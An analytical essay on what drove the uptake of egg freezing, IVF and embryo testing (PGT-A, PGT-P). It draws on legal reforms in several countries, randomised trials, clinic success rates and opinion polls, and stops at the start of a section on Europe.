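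Until 2022, a British woman who froze her eggs for non-medical reasons had to use them within ten years or let the clinic destroy them. Patients with a medical need could extend storage ten years at a time, up to 55 years, according to the UK government's *Gamete (egg, sperm) and embryo storage limits*. During the pandemic, the government gave everyone with eggs already in storage two more years. On 1 July 2022, the 55-year maximum became available to all patients if they renew their consent every ten years, according to HFEA's *New law comes into force giving greater flexibility for fertility patients*.

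The old ten-year limit penalised women who froze their eggs young, when the eggs are best. Someone who did so at 28 had to use them by 38, but the average British patient who thaws her eggs is 40. The BMJ's *The new UK storage limit for gametes and embryos* (2022) predicted that the reform would let patients start freezing eggs in their early twenties.

The first full year under the new law looks like a clear success for that theory:

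| Year | British egg-freezing cycles | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,576 | – |
| 2021 | 4,215 | 28% |
| 2022 | 4,700 | 12% |
| 2023 | 6,900 | 47% |
| 2024 | about 7,000 | about 1% |

The first two counts come from Social Care Today's *‘Dramatic’ increase in UK women choosing to freeze their eggs* and the next two from HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2023*. The last count is 7% of the just over 100,000 cycles the HFEA reports for 2024.

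The jump in 2023 did not last. From 2021 to 2024, growth averaged 18% a year, slower than before the reform. The 2021 count is probably too low, so the true rate may be even lower. The earlier growth may also have been unusual, because some experts thought the pandemic had prompted women to freeze their eggs. The reform, though permanent, might have moved some purchases into 2023 without changing the trend, or the timing might be a coincidence.

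Patients' ages offer some support for a real effect. Based on figures in the HFEA's evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, cycles rose by 67% between 2022 and 2023 among patients aged 30 to 34, by 53% among those aged 35 to 37, and by about 30% at all other ages combined. A longer limit should matter more to a woman of 32 than to one of 37, who could have stored her eggs until she was 47 under the ten-year limit. But the average age at freezing was still 35 in 2023, so the expected rush of women in their early twenties had not happened.

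The reform may have a larger effect on the return rate. The old ten-year deadline forced each patient to decide what to do with her eggs, but she can now put the decision off for decades. In 2023 British patients thawed eggs in only about 700 cycles, a tenth of the number in which they froze them. The stock of unused eggs could grow for a long time even if sales stay flat.

All this growth took place under a strict licensing system. The HFEA inspects every clinic at least every two years, and clinics must offer counselling before they freeze a patient's eggs. These rules add work for clinics, but the number of patients still rose eightfold in a decade. However, the HFEA has no power over advertising, and it told the inquiry that more fertility services, including some online, now fall outside the law it enforces.

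### Who may be treated: France and China

The law changed more sharply in France, where elective egg freezing was almost entirely illegal until the bioethics law of 2 August 2021. The main exception had allowed childless women who donated eggs to keep some for themselves. Women can now have eggs collected for their own use from their 29th birthday until their 37th.

Legal uptake of egg freezing in France was almost certain to rise, so a forecaster can learn little from the direction of the change. Its size is also hard to interpret, because the law changed the legality and the price of elective freezing at the same time. French health insurance pays for the egg collection, and the patient pays only a modest storage fee. The law also opened IVF to single women and female couples, who needed appointments at many of the same clinics, and it kept elective freezing largely out of the commercial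 sector. A waiting list could therefore reflect strong demand, scarce clinics or both.

In China, by contrast, health ministry rules from 2003 bar clinics from giving single women assisted reproduction, and hospitals apply the rules to egg freezing. In 2018, a Beijing hospital turned away Xu Zaozao, an unmarried woman seeking to freeze her eggs. She sued the hospital and lost, and a Beijing court rejected her final appeal in August 2024.

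A rule requiring patients to be married to a man would leave most of the British IVF market intact but remove nearly all of the market for egg freezing. Single patients accounted for 89% of British egg-freezing cycles between 2018 and 2022, while single patients and female same-sex couples together made up only about 12% of British IVF patients in 2024. Single Chinese women might want egg freezing more or less than British ones do, but we can't learn this from an adoption curve for China, because it includes only the people the rules allow to have the procedure.

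### Bans on embryo testing

Germany, Italy and Switzerland each restricted PGT and later relented, though none of them went as far as the United States.

Germany's Embryo Protection Act took effect in 1991, and most clinics interpreted it as forbidding preimplantation genetic testing (PGT). In 2010 the Federal Court of Justice acquitted a doctor who had tested embryos and then reported himself to the authorities. Parliament responded in 2011 by allowing PGT where there is a high risk of a serious inherited disease, miscarriage or stillbirth. An ethics commission has to approve each case.

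Swiss law banned PGT until voters approved a constitutional amendment in 2015 and a new law in 2016. Since September 2017, clinics have been able to test embryos for serious inherited diseases and for abnormal numbers of chromosomes.

Italy's 2004 law let clinics create no more than three embryos at a time and required all of the embryos to be transferred together, which left little reason to test them. The Constitutional Court struck down the three-embryo limit in 2009, and in 2015 it allowed fertile couples who carry a serious genetic disease to use PGT.

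Under the Italian restriction, clinics often collected more eggs than they could legally fertilise, so for years they offered to freeze the spare ones, as ASRM noted in its 2013 guideline. One Italian study followed 940 thaws of such eggs, and the largest observational studies of the technique came from Italy. The patients were infertile couples working around a law on embryos, but a forecaster who saw only the Italian egg-freezing figures might have inferred an unusual desire to postpone motherhood.

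The European totals combine many countries, so they don't show how much PGT grew after each change. Legalisation might produce only a small market because of how the laws are worded. The German law allows the test for the families with the strongest need, but excludes most of the ordinary IVF patients who made PGT-A common in America.

British and American rules differ most on PGT-P. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the HFEA has approved, and may not use PGT-P to choose between them. No American federal law stops a company from selling PGT-P. Several companies advertise scores for disease risk, and some also offer scores for height or intelligence. The British rule binds clinics but not foreign companies, so a British patient who has a permitted test and obtains the raw data could send it to America for scoring. Her clinic still could not lawfully use the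 scores to pick an embryo.

Neither country publishes a count of PGT-P users, so we cannot work out how much uptake the British rule prevents. Lifting the rule might not create a large market quickly, because even in the United States, people who choose IVF just to screen their embryos remain a small share of patients.

### Patients who go abroad

If patients go abroad for treatment that is banned at home, national figures make the ban look more effective than it is. The best European evidence is a survey by Françoise Shenfield and colleagues, *Cross border reproductive care in six European countries* (2010). Clinics in countries that attracted foreign patients collected 1,230 questionnaires from those patients. Almost a third of the patients came from Italy, 14% from Germany and 9% from France. Among the Italians, 71% gave legal restrictions at home as a reason for travelling, as did 80%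 of the Germans and 65% of the French.

The survey covers only people who travelled abroad for treatment, so it does not show what share of would-be patients did so. People who could not afford to go, or could not take time off work, appear in neither the survey nor their home country's register. Using a foreign chatbot takes far less effort than having treatment abroad, so a national ban on a chatbot might be easier to evade than a ban on a treatment.

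Travel also makes it harder to measure the effect of ending a ban. Some of the first patients at newly legal clinics would otherwise have gone to Spain or Belgium, so they add to the national count without adding to the total number of people having the treatment.

### When demand changes the law

Most of these comparisons have a more basic weakness, which is that rules often change because demand has already grown. In its current opinion, ASRM's ethics committee treats elective egg freezing as a medical innovation entering normal practice, partly because more women are seeking it and more doctors are providing it. In Britain, the ten-year limit had drawn strong criticism before the government changed it. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit such reforms with growth that was already under way.

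An unexpected legal change is more informative, because demand did not cause it. On 16 February 2024, the Alabama Supreme Court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under the state's law on the wrongful death of a minor. The case was brought by couples whose embryos had been destroyed in an accident at a hospital in Mobile. The ruling exposed clinics to lawsuits over a routine part of their work, though it did not ban IVF. Within a week, the University of Alabama at Birmingham and at least two other providers had paused treatment.

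This was a brief fall in supply; patients still wanted IVF. On 6 March, 19 days after the ruling, the governor signed a law protecting clinics from liability for damage to embryos, and the university resumed treatment almost immediately. The law left the court's view of embryos in place.

A pause of about two weeks would barely show in annual statistics, especially in a state where IVF accounted for only 0.6% of births in 2021. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, and clinics could reschedule many of the postponed cycles. But a patient who had already started her injections could lose the whole cycle.

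Some effects may last longer. The hospital in Mobile announced that it would stop offering IVF at the end of 2024 because of the continuing risk of lawsuits. ASRM's ethics committee thinks state laws restricting what people can do with embryos may lead more patients to freeze eggs instead, much as the Italian limit did.

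## Clinical trials and what clinics did with them

Many clinics had been selling egg freezing for years by the time ASRM stopped calling it experimental. Clinics also treated many people with IVF, and later tested many embryos, before a large randomised trial had shown that either led to more births. (In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment.) The missing trials hardly mattered for IVF, because doctors and patients could see for themselves that it worked, which they can't do with embryo testing.

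### Why IVF could spread without a trial

A woman whose fallopian tubes are completely blocked has almost no chance of conceiving naturally, so if she has a baby after IVF, the treatment almost certainly made the difference. A single birth is enough to show that IVF can work, without a comparison group, but doctors had to count their attempts to find out how often it worked. The evidence is weaker for couples whose infertility has no known cause, since some of them conceive while they wait for treatment.

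PGT-A offers a much less visible benefit. The patient is already having IVF and might well have a baby without the test, so a birth tells her nothing about whether the test helped. Suppose that testing raises the chance of pregnancy from each transfer from 46% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need roughly this many patients in each group:

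7.84 × (0.46 × 0.54 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.50 − 0.46)² ≈ 2,440

(7.84 is the standard multiplier for those two percentages.) That is nearly 5,000 patients in all. A doctor who performs a few hundred transfers a year could sincerely believe that the test works, or that it doesn't, without having enough cases to know.

### The first version lowered birth rates

In the original form of PGT-A, an embryologist removed one cell from each embryo on the third day. A laboratory then used fluorescent probes (FISH) to count 5 to 10 of the 24 kinds of human chromosome. Embryos with the wrong number usually fail to implant or end in miscarriage, so not transferring them should raise the birth rate. Most IVF specialists had accepted this reasoning by 2007, according to *Preimplantation genetic screening (PGS) still in search of a clinical application* (Gleicher, Kushnir and Barad, 2014). The three work at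 a New York fertility centre and are firm critics of the test.

In July 2007 Mastenbroek and colleagues published a trial in 408 women aged 35 to 41, an age group the test was supposed to help. They randomly assigned 206 women to IVF with screening and 202 to IVF without it, for up to three cycles each. Of the women assigned to screening, 49 (24%) had a baby, against 71 (35%) of the others. Screening cut the chance of a birth by about a third, though the true reduction could plausibly have been between 8% and 50%. *Novel embryo selection strategies*, a review of such techniques, attributes the test's wide use to several assumptions that proved false, including that removing a cell does not affect an embryo's chance of implanting.

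Professional societies responded quickly. On 17 October 2007, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that the evidence did not support screening as a way to improve birth rates (*ASRM Issues New Report on Preimplantation Genetic Testing*, 2007). The European and British societies also declared screening ineffective.

Gleicher and colleagues credit the trial with reducing the use of screening worldwide. The best available check on this claim is a data series from ESHRE's consortium of testing centres, which report voluntarily.

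| Year | Centres reporting | Egg collections with chromosome screening | Egg collections with single-gene tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 57 | 3,753 | 1,203 |
| 2008 | 53 | 3,401 | 1,363 |
| 2009 | 60 | 3,551 | 1,597 |

*ESHRE PGD Consortium data collection XI* (Goossens, Traeger-Synodinos and colleagues, 2012) gives the figures for 2008, and *ESHRE PGD Consortium data collection XII* (Moutou, Goossens and colleagues, 2014) gives those for 2009. In two years, screening per centre fell by 10%, while single-gene tests, which the trial had not examined, rose by 26% per centre. If screening would have grown at that rate without the trial, it ended up nearly 30% below that level. This estimate is rough, because different centres reported each year and some may have abandoned screening before the trial.

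So the trial probably stopped the growth of screening but did not end the practice. Two years after the best trial to date found that screening reduced births, these centres were still using it for more patients than all their other embryo tests combined.

### A new version and a new wait for evidence

Supporters of screening argued that the method had failed but the idea was still sound. The newer test, which clinics now use on day five or six, takes cells from the embryo's outer layer, which will become the placenta, and covers every chromosome. *ESHRE PGD Consortium data collection XIV-XV*, by De Rycke, Goossens and colleagues, reports that laboratories were already replacing FISH with newer tests in 2011 and 2012.

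The redesign also made the old trials largely irrelevant. The University of Melbourne's review for patients, *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy (PGT-A testing) in IVF* (2026), produced with the evidence network Cochrane, excludes ten trials because they used FISH. That is sensible, but it means a new version of a test can return to the market without the old trials counting against it. In 2013, Gleicher and colleagues searched for trials of the new version and found none that counted every patient from the start of treatment.

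Large trials came several years later. The STAR trial (2019), which ASRM's *The use of preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy* (2024) summarises, took place at 34 clinics. It randomly assigned 661 women aged 25 to 40, each with at least two embryos suitable for testing, to PGT-A or to the usual method, in which an embryologist picks the embryo that looks best. The researchers counted pregnancies that reached 20 weeks, not births:

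| STAR trial | With PGT-A | Without PGT-A |
|---|---|---|
| Women assigned | 330 | 331 |
| Women who had a transfer | 274 | 313 |
| Pregnant at 20 weeks, per transfer | 50% | 46% |
| Pregnant at 20 weeks, per woman assigned | 41.8% | 43.5% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but they were in opposite directions. The rate per transfer leaves out women who never had a transfer, and the group with testing had three times as many of them, some because no embryo passed. A clinic can therefore quote an accurate success rate per transfer that makes PGT-A look better than it is for a patient deciding whether to start treatment.

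Yan, Qin and colleagues (2021) measured births among 1,212 women aged 20 to 37 at 14 Chinese centres. All had at least three good embryos, and each could have up to three transfers within a year, one embryo at a time. Of the women assigned to PGT-A, 77.2% had a baby, compared with 81.8% of those assigned to ordinary IVF. The trial was designed to test whether ordinary IVF was at least nearly as good as IVF with PGT-A, and it clearly was. It is less certain that PGT-A reduced births, because the margin of error runs from no difference to a reduction of 9.2 percentage points.

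A test for defective embryos can fail to increase births because it can't improve an embryo. If a patient will transfer all her embryos one after another, a perfect test would spare her some failed attempts but leave her total chance of a baby unchanged. An imperfect test lowers that chance, because the clinic discards some embryos that would have become babies. ASRM describes a study that ran PGT-A on stored samples from embryos that had produced 76 infants. The test would have ruled out about one in six of them, though the samples were two to three years old, which may have affected the results.

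American clinics did not wait for these trials:

| Year | Evidence or guidance | Share of US IVF cycles with PGT |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Mastenbroek trial finds fewer births; ASRM finds no support for screening | about 4% |
| 2014 | Review finds no adequate trial of the new version | 14% |
| 2018 | ASRM: value "has yet to be determined" | 38% |
| 2019 | STAR finds no overall gain | 44% |
| 2021 | Yan trial finds no gain in births | 52% of transfers |
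| 2024 | ASRM: routine value "has not been demonstrated" | – |

The 2018 wording comes from an earlier ASRM opinion, *The use of preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy (PGT-A)* (2018). The shares cover every kind of PGT, but most of it is probably PGT-A. From 2014 to 2019 the logit growth rate was (−0.24 + 1.82) / 5 ≈ 0.31 a year, faster than any of the fertility series in the registry comparison. Almost all of that growth came before STAR was published, so the absence of good evidence did not hold PGT-A back. It is harder to say whether earlier trials would have held it back.

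### The case for PGT-A

ASRM does say in its opinion that PGT-A may help older patients, especially those who produce plenty of eggs. This is biologically plausible because the share of abnormal embryos rises steeply with age. In the trials of younger women, the test had fewer abnormal embryos to find. The average age in the Chinese trial was 29, and only 17% of the embryos had clearly abnormal chromosome numbers.

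The main trial in older women, *In vitro fertilization with preimplantation genetic diagnosis for aneuploidies* (2017), recruited 326 women aged 38 to 41, of whom 205 completed it. According to ASRM, 36% of cycles with testing led to a birth, against 21.9% without. Once the researchers included frozen embryos that patients used over the next six months, the figures were 37% with testing and 33.3% without, and the difference was no longer significant.

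A London pilot trial found a larger gap. Beebeejaun, Bakalova and colleagues (2025) report in *Preimplantation Genetic Testing for Aneuploidy Versus Morphological Selection in Women Aged 35–42* that 72% of women with PGT-A gave birth after up to three transfers, compared with 52% of women without it. With only 50 women in each group, the result was not significant after adjustment for age and other differences. It justifies a bigger trial, but recruiting may be difficult because fewer people will accept random assignment once a test is popular. The researchers list a preference for buying PGT-A privately (19%) among the barriers to recruitment.

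National registries have far more patients, but they compare people who chose the test with people who didn't. In 2019, among American women aged 43 or over, 53.7% of tested embryos implanted, compared with 7.4% of untested ones. This gap isn't decisive evidence for the test, because most embryos at that age are abnormal and a woman enters the tested group only if she has an embryo that passed. Many women of 43 have none.

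A better analysis starts from egg collection. *Success rates with preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy in good prognosis patients* (2024) used data on 56,469 American egg collections from 2016 to 2019 to estimate the chance of a birth from all the embryos each collection produced. Compared with similar patients who skipped the test, those who had PGT-A were 4% less likely to have a baby if they were under 35, 4% more likely at 35 to 37, and 14% more likely at 38 to 40.

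This pattern fits the biology, but the comparison may still make PGT-A look more effective than it is. The study covered women with at least five fertilised eggs who went on to a transfer, so it seems to leave out those whose embryos all failed the test. The researchers adjusted for measured differences, but not for a doctor's hunch about which patients would do well. *Effectiveness of in vitro fertilization with preimplantation genetic screening* (2016), a reanalysis of earlier American data, concluded that such selection probably explained the better results in older women.

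The evidence on miscarriage is stronger. In the Chinese trial, 8.7% of women in the PGT-A group lost a pregnancy, against 12.6% of the others. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Preimplantation genetic testing for aneuploidy versus no genetic testing*, studied 450 couples with severe male infertility. Birth rates were almost identical (60.4% with PGT-A and 60.9% without), but 11.1% of women in the PGT-A group lost a pregnancy, against 22.7% of the others. In 2024, before that paper was published, ASRM called the effect on miscarriage unclear. The University of Melbourne review now concludes that PGT-A reduces miscarriages by about 3 per 100 people after the first transfer.

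PGT-A can also make patients more willing to transfer one embryo at a time. In a trial that ASRM describes, transferring one tested embryo led to nearly the same pregnancy rate as transferring two untested ones (60.7% and 65.1%). None of the pregnancies from a single tested embryo were twins, while 31 of the 56 from two untested embryos were multiple. Testing makes treatment safer for a patient who would otherwise insist on transferring two. But she could avoid most of the risk of twins without paying for a test by having one untested embryo transferred at a time, as the women in the Chinese trial did.

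Many patients may therefore be buying something worthwhile other than a better chance of a baby. In one model based on data from 8,998 patients, PGT-A left the total number of births unchanged but shortened treatment by four months. A woman who has already had two miscarriages might gladly pay for that, and a forecaster who looked only at birth rates would underestimate how much she wants the test.

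### Sperm injection, frozen eggs and polygenic scores

Clinics use intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI), which injects a single sperm into each egg, even for couples with no sign of male infertility. All 1,212 women in Yan and colleagues' trial had ICSI, although about two-thirds of the couples had neither male infertility nor a combination of causes on record. The researchers chose it because they did not know until day five whose embryos they would test.

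Laboratories that test embryos often prefer ICSI because stray sperm might contaminate the DNA sample. ASRM says nobody has demonstrated this risk and PGT-A does not routinely need ICSI, but it considers ICSI a reasonable precaution for PGT-M. Embryo testing, which is optional, has therefore increased the use of ICSI, another optional extra, with little evidence that ICSI was necessary.

A clinic can quickly show that frozen eggs survive thawing, but it must wait to learn how many of this year's egg-freezing customers will have a baby from them. In *Freezing first*, Klein, Conway and colleagues count at least 457 American programmes that offer egg freezing and fewer than five that have published results from thawed eggs in a peer-reviewed journal. They warn that selling a treatment without a record of success could undermine trust in the field.

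Their own clinic, Extend Fertility in New York, reports a success rate of 70.3% for patients who froze eggs at 40 or younger (97 ongoing pregnancies or births from 138 thawing cycles). But across all ages, only 144 of the clinic's 271 thawing cycles had led to a transfer. In 50 of the others, no eggs survived, no embryos developed far enough, or every embryo failed PGT-A. Counting these failed cycles, and allowing for the few that belonged to older patients, lowers the success rate at 40 or younger to between 52% and 56%. That rate could still change, because patients in 60 cycles had stored embryos they had not yet tried to use.

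Another centre found a lower rate by counting every patient who returned. In *Clinical outcomes and utilization from over a decade of planned oocyte cryopreservation* (2021), 32.4% of the 68 patients who came back for their eggs had a baby from them. None of the six who had frozen eggs at 40 or older did. Much of the gap between 70% and 32% comes from whom each clinic counted, so a customer comparing the two figures could wrongly conclude that one clinic was twice as good.

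Both difficulties are extreme for PGT-P. Its scores for conditions such as Alzheimer's disease are based on studies of adults' DNA. Researchers would have to assign couples at random and follow their children into old age to find out directly whether choosing embryos this way prevents Alzheimer's. No such trial exists, and companies sell the test based on the statistical prediction, for up to several thousand dollars on top of IVF.

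Ruth Lathi, a professor of obstetrics at Stanford who has studied PGT-P, told Axios that having IVF purely for this test adds a great deal of stress with "no proven benefit", and that the scores could lead patients to discard embryos wrongly. Maria Katz, a genetic counsellor at the testing company Orchid Health, replied that a high score means only an increased risk, and that discouraging the test would be paternalistic. Parents won't be able to settle the argument from experience. If choosing an embryo by its score cut a child's risk of some disease from 10% to 8%, two families in every hundred would benefit, but they couldn't tell that they had.

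### When evidence slows uptake

Britain and the United States had the same research on PGT-A but used the test very differently. Theobald, SenGupta and Harper (2020), in *The status of preimplantation genetic testing in the UK and USA*, found that between 2014 and 2016 the share of cycles with any form of PGT rose from 13% to 27% in the United States but stayed under 2% in Britain. In 2016, only 406 of Britain's 68,920 cycles used PGT-A. Price does not explain the difference, since the test could cost over £3,000 in Britain and up to $12,000 in the United States.

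Theobald and colleagues point to differences in who pays. The NHS funded about 40% of British treatment and would not pay for PGT-A, whereas Americans who were already paying for IVF themselves may have been more willing to pay for the test as well. This fits the higher rate of testing in American states without insurance mandates. But it can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of British cycles were private, and even if every PGT-A cycle was among them, only 1% of private cycles would have included the test.

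The HFEA also gave PGT-A a red rating, its lowest, on a web page for patients, and joined professional bodies in urging clinics to be careful with unproven extras. Theobald and colleagues cite 2018 versions of the rating and the advice, so these are unlikely to explain the low figures of 2014 to 2016. British doctors may already have been more cautious.

These cases suggest that weak evidence slows uptake less when patients pay for themselves and can't easily judge the result. A public insurer can refuse to pay until it sees proof, but when patients pay, no one requires that proof unless a regulator or their own doctor does. Australia's Medicare covers PGT-M but not PGT-A, yet the University of Melbourne estimates that about 60,000 Australian IVF cycles have used the current form of PGT-A since 2014.

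The stall in screening after 2007 does not fit this rule well. Patients then could not judge the results any better than patients now, yet a single trial was apparently enough to halt the growth. The most likely reason is that Mastenbroek and colleagues found harm, while STAR found no difference. A doctor can keep offering a test that makes no difference to births, particularly if it spares some patients a miscarriage, but it is much harder to defend one that lowers their chance of having a baby. Even then, the effect lasted only until a new version of screening arrived. Yan and colleagues' result, which leans towards harm, would help test whether such findings slow uptake, but it appeared in November 2021, too late to affect that year's figure of 52% of American transfers.

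## Surveys of approval and stigma

Some couples can afford IVF, live near a clinic and believe it works, but still avoid it because they think it is wrong or dread what their families would say. Opinion polls are the main record of these attitudes. Polling in the United States began before the first IVF birth and shows that approval has changed much faster than use.

### Before and after the first birth

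Louis Harris and Associates polled Americans about IVF for Life magazine in 1969, nine years before the first IVF birth. In that poll, 18% said they would use IVF if they were infertile. According to slides published by the National Academies, 35% of respondents approved of IVF in cases of disease or disability.

Gallup asked again in August 1978, days after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, reports that 93% of the 2,684 adults interviewed had heard about the baby. About 60% favoured IVF and 28% opposed it. Asked whether they would have the procedure themselves if they wanted a child and could not otherwise have one, 53% said yes and 36% said no.

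Gallup's wording probably inflated the 60% in favour. People could oppose IVF because it was "not natural", or favour it because it would give a child to couples who could not otherwise have one. The second reason is much more appealing than the first, and neither suits someone worried about the baby's health. The question about personal use is closer to the one Harris asked, so the rise from 18% to 53% is better evidence that opinion shifted.

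It is less certain that the birth caused the swing, because opinion had nine years to change. The birth did settle doctors' argument about whether IVF could produce a normal baby. The Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group critical of "designer babies", disputes the story that the public first rejected IVF, and recalls the joy and hope that greeted Louise Brown. Gallup's figures support that account of 1978, but the doubters in the Harris poll were surveyed in 1969.

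The swing was soon over, whatever caused it. In Australia, support for IVF for infertile married couples was already 77% in 1981, the year of a series of IVF births there, and had risen only to 86% by 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*.

### How wording changes the answer

Recent American polls all find majority support for IVF, ranging from 53% in Verasight's *Americans broadly support IVF access* to 82% in Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*. The table also includes two Pew Research Center polls, one from 2013 and one later, and a poll by Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023), who were mainly studying embryo testing.

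| Poll | What people could answer | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, spring 2013 | Morally acceptable, morally wrong, not a moral issue | 33% acceptable, 46% not a moral issue | 12% |
| Meyer and colleagues, January 2022 | The same, plus "not sure" | 78% for the first and third answers together | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, April 2024 | Access to IVF is a good thing, a bad thing, not sure | 70% | 8% |
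| Gallup, May 2024 | Morally acceptable or morally wrong | 82% | 10% |
| Verasight, November 2024 | Patients have a right to IVF: yes, yes with restrictions, unsure, no | 52.9% yes, 21.3% with restrictions | 11.2% |

Moral acceptance of IVF has hardly changed since 2013. That year, 33% of Pew's respondents called IVF morally acceptable, and another 46% chose Pew's option "not a moral issue". Together they make up 79%, close to the 82% who called it morally acceptable in Gallup's 2024 survey. Comparing only the 33% with the 82% would wrongly suggest that acceptance had more than doubled.

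Verasight's two favourable answers add up to 74.2%, the figure people tend to quote. Its example of a restriction was a ban on discarding unused embryos, which would change how clinics work. Some of the 74.2% may therefore support a kind of IVF that most American patients don't have. Gallup found a similar divide, with 49% accepting the destruction of frozen embryos and 43% calling it wrong. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) found that four in ten adults neither favoured nor opposed making it illegal to destroy embryos, while a quarter favoured such a law and a third opposed it.

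Support can also fall during a single questionnaire. *Public Awareness, Perceptions, and Preferences in Fertility Treatment* (Parnell, Copeland and Minjeur, 2026) reanalysed a 2025 poll that asked 1,002 voters about their support for IVF at the start and again at the end. In between, the pollsters presented medical risks, questions about embryos and arguments for government oversight. Support fell from 81.5% to 71.4%. The data come from the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Poll* (2025), and Parnell and colleagues favour an alternative to IVF, so the result is best read as a test of one side's arguments.

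### Approval moved faster than use

The rise in willingness from 18% to 53% in nine years is a logit growth rate of:

(ln(0.53/0.47) − ln(0.18/0.82)) / 9 = (0.12 + 1.52) / 9 ≈ 0.18 a year

IVF's share of British births has grown at 0.04 a year. In the United States, more than half of adults said they would use IVF if they needed it, and 46 years later IVF accounted for 2.8% of births.

Most of that gap exists because the 53% figure is conditional on needing IVF, and most women don't need it. IHPL (2025), a health policy institute at Loma Linda University, cites a national survey in which about 13.4% of women aged 15 to 49 experienced infertility. If 53% of them had used IVF, about 7% of all women would have used it (0.53 × 13.4%). Nugent and Chandra estimated that 1.6% of women aged 20 to 49 had. Lack of need therefore accounts for the drop from 53% to 7%, and everything else, including price,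 injections and cheaper treatments that worked first, accounts for the remaining factor of about four.

The figure of 1.6% of all women is equivalent to about 12% of infertile women, which is closer to the 18% in the 1969 poll than to the 53% in the 1978 poll. The match is probably luck, but a forecaster who waited for the better-informed 1978 poll would have been less accurate than one who used the 1969 poll.

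People can approve of IVF for others without going through the treatment themselves, which is hard work. Tom Molinaro, a fertility doctor quoted in The Week's *Will sex become purely recreational by 2050?*, thought many people who had to have IVF did not want it. Jim Toner, then president of SART, said he would find it hard to recommend IVF to anyone who didn't need it.

Approval may still raise use indirectly, because people who will never need IVF can vote to pay for it. Pew Research Center's *A growing share of Americans say they've had fertility treatments* (2023) found that 61% of respondents thought health insurance should cover fertility treatment, while 14% thought it should not. Public sympathy also helps explain why Alabama's legislature protected the state's clinics so quickly. But most American states do not require comprehensive cover, so approval is slow to raise use in this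 way too.

### Willingness to choose an embryo

Approval of embryo testing depends heavily on its purpose. In a 2004 American survey cited in the National Academies slides, 68% approved of selecting embryos to avoid a fatal childhood disease, 58% to avoid a cancer that develops in adulthood, and 28% for strength or intelligence.

Meyer and colleagues asked people whether they would use PGT-P themselves. In January 2022 they surveyed 6,823 American adults and randomly assigned each person to one of three services: PGT-P, editing an embryo's genes, or, as a familiar benchmark, a course to prepare a child for the SAT, the American college admissions test. They then asked each person two questions about that service, in random order.

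Respondents said whether the service was morally acceptable, morally wrong or not a moral issue. They also rated how likely they would be, from 0 to 100%, to use it to improve a child's chance of attending one of the top 100 colleges. They were told to assume that the service was free and would raise that chance from 3% to 5%. For the two genetic services, they were also to assume that the service was safe and that they were already having IVF. A random half were told that one in ten people in their position used the service, and the other half that nine in ten did.

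| | SAT course | PGT-P | Gene editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moral objection | 76% | 58% | 41% |
| Average stated likelihood of use | 69% | 43% | 34% |
| More than 50% likely to use it | 68% | 38% | 28% |
| Gain in average likelihood when told nine in ten use it | 4 points | 5 points | 4 points |

Interest in PGT-P was well over half as high as interest in an ordinary course. It was higher among people with a degree (48%, against 40% for the rest) and among those under 35 (48%), who are the most likely to be having children. The younger group was no more likely to approve of PGT-P morally, so groups with similar moral views can differ in their willingness to use it.

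Other people's behaviour had a small effect. Raising the share of people said to use PGT-P by 80 percentage points raised intentions to use it by 5 points, or about 0.06 points for each point. If a price cut raised uptake by 10 points and this ratio held throughout, the new users would attract about 0.6 points more, and further rounds of imitation would bring the total rise to about 10.7 points. Imitation this weak would not cause a runaway rise in uptake. The real effect could be larger, though, because a sentence in a questionnaire is a weak substitute for a sister or a colleague who has used the test.

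The assumption about IVF limits what these results can forecast. IVF accounts for 2.8% of American births, so if 43% of those births came from embryos chosen this way, they would make up 1.2% of all births. The survey did not measure how many people would start IVF to get the test, or pay several thousand dollars for it. Meyer (2023), announcing the results online, described the interest as "superficial". According to the paper, though, the figures could be too low for other uses, because getting a child into college is a particularly controversial reason for testing embryos.

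### Could approval of selection rise as IVF's did?

Earlier surveys found much less support for selecting embryos for intelligence. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry on a website for the effective altruism movement, lists approval rates of 28%, 13% and 19% in studies from 2004, 2009 and 2015, respectively. Although their own forecast was cautious, Shulman and Bostrom thought such figures were a poor guide to the future. They argued that Americans were about as unenthusiastic about IVF in 1969 but changed their minds once it had worked.

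A swing as large as IVF's over nine years would raise approval from 28% to about 67% (in logits, −0.94 + 1.64 = 0.70). The Center for Genetics and Society's *Study Reveals Public Opinion on Polygenic Embryo Screening for IVF* (2024) describes a survey in which about three-quarters of American adults supported PGT-P for health conditions, but only about a third approved of it for traits unrelated to disease. That is about five points above the 28% of 20 years earlier, and differences in wording could account for the whole rise. The 58% that Meyer and colleagues found is not comparable, because their moral question covered medical and non-medical traits together and the total includes people who saw no moral issue.

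Shulman and Bostrom could reply that no famous birth has yet shown that selection for intelligence works, as Louise Brown's did for IVF. But it is hard to see how one birth could show this, since nobody can tell whether a clever child would have been just as clever without the test.

People who feared that IVF would harm babies could change their minds when it didn't. But in the 2004 survey, two-thirds of Americans already accepted embryo selection for a fatal disease, so most of those who rejected it for intelligence must have objected to the purpose, and a successful birth doesn't address that objection. Familiarity also doesn't always bring approval. *What the man in the street thinks about human enhancement* (Cook, 2016) describes a review of 17 polls over 30 years, which concluded that Americans supported gene therapy for seriously ill patients but opposed it in embryos.

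The precedent shows that low approval of an untried technology can rise quickly, and 28% is a higher starting point than 18%, but it gives little reason to expect the same rise here. Meyer and colleagues also cite IVF as a precedent, and write that over 60% of Americans both supported it and would consider using it in 1978. Gallup's figures were 60% for support and 53% for willingness to consider using it, and even the lower figure was far above later use.

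### Approval and wealth across Europe

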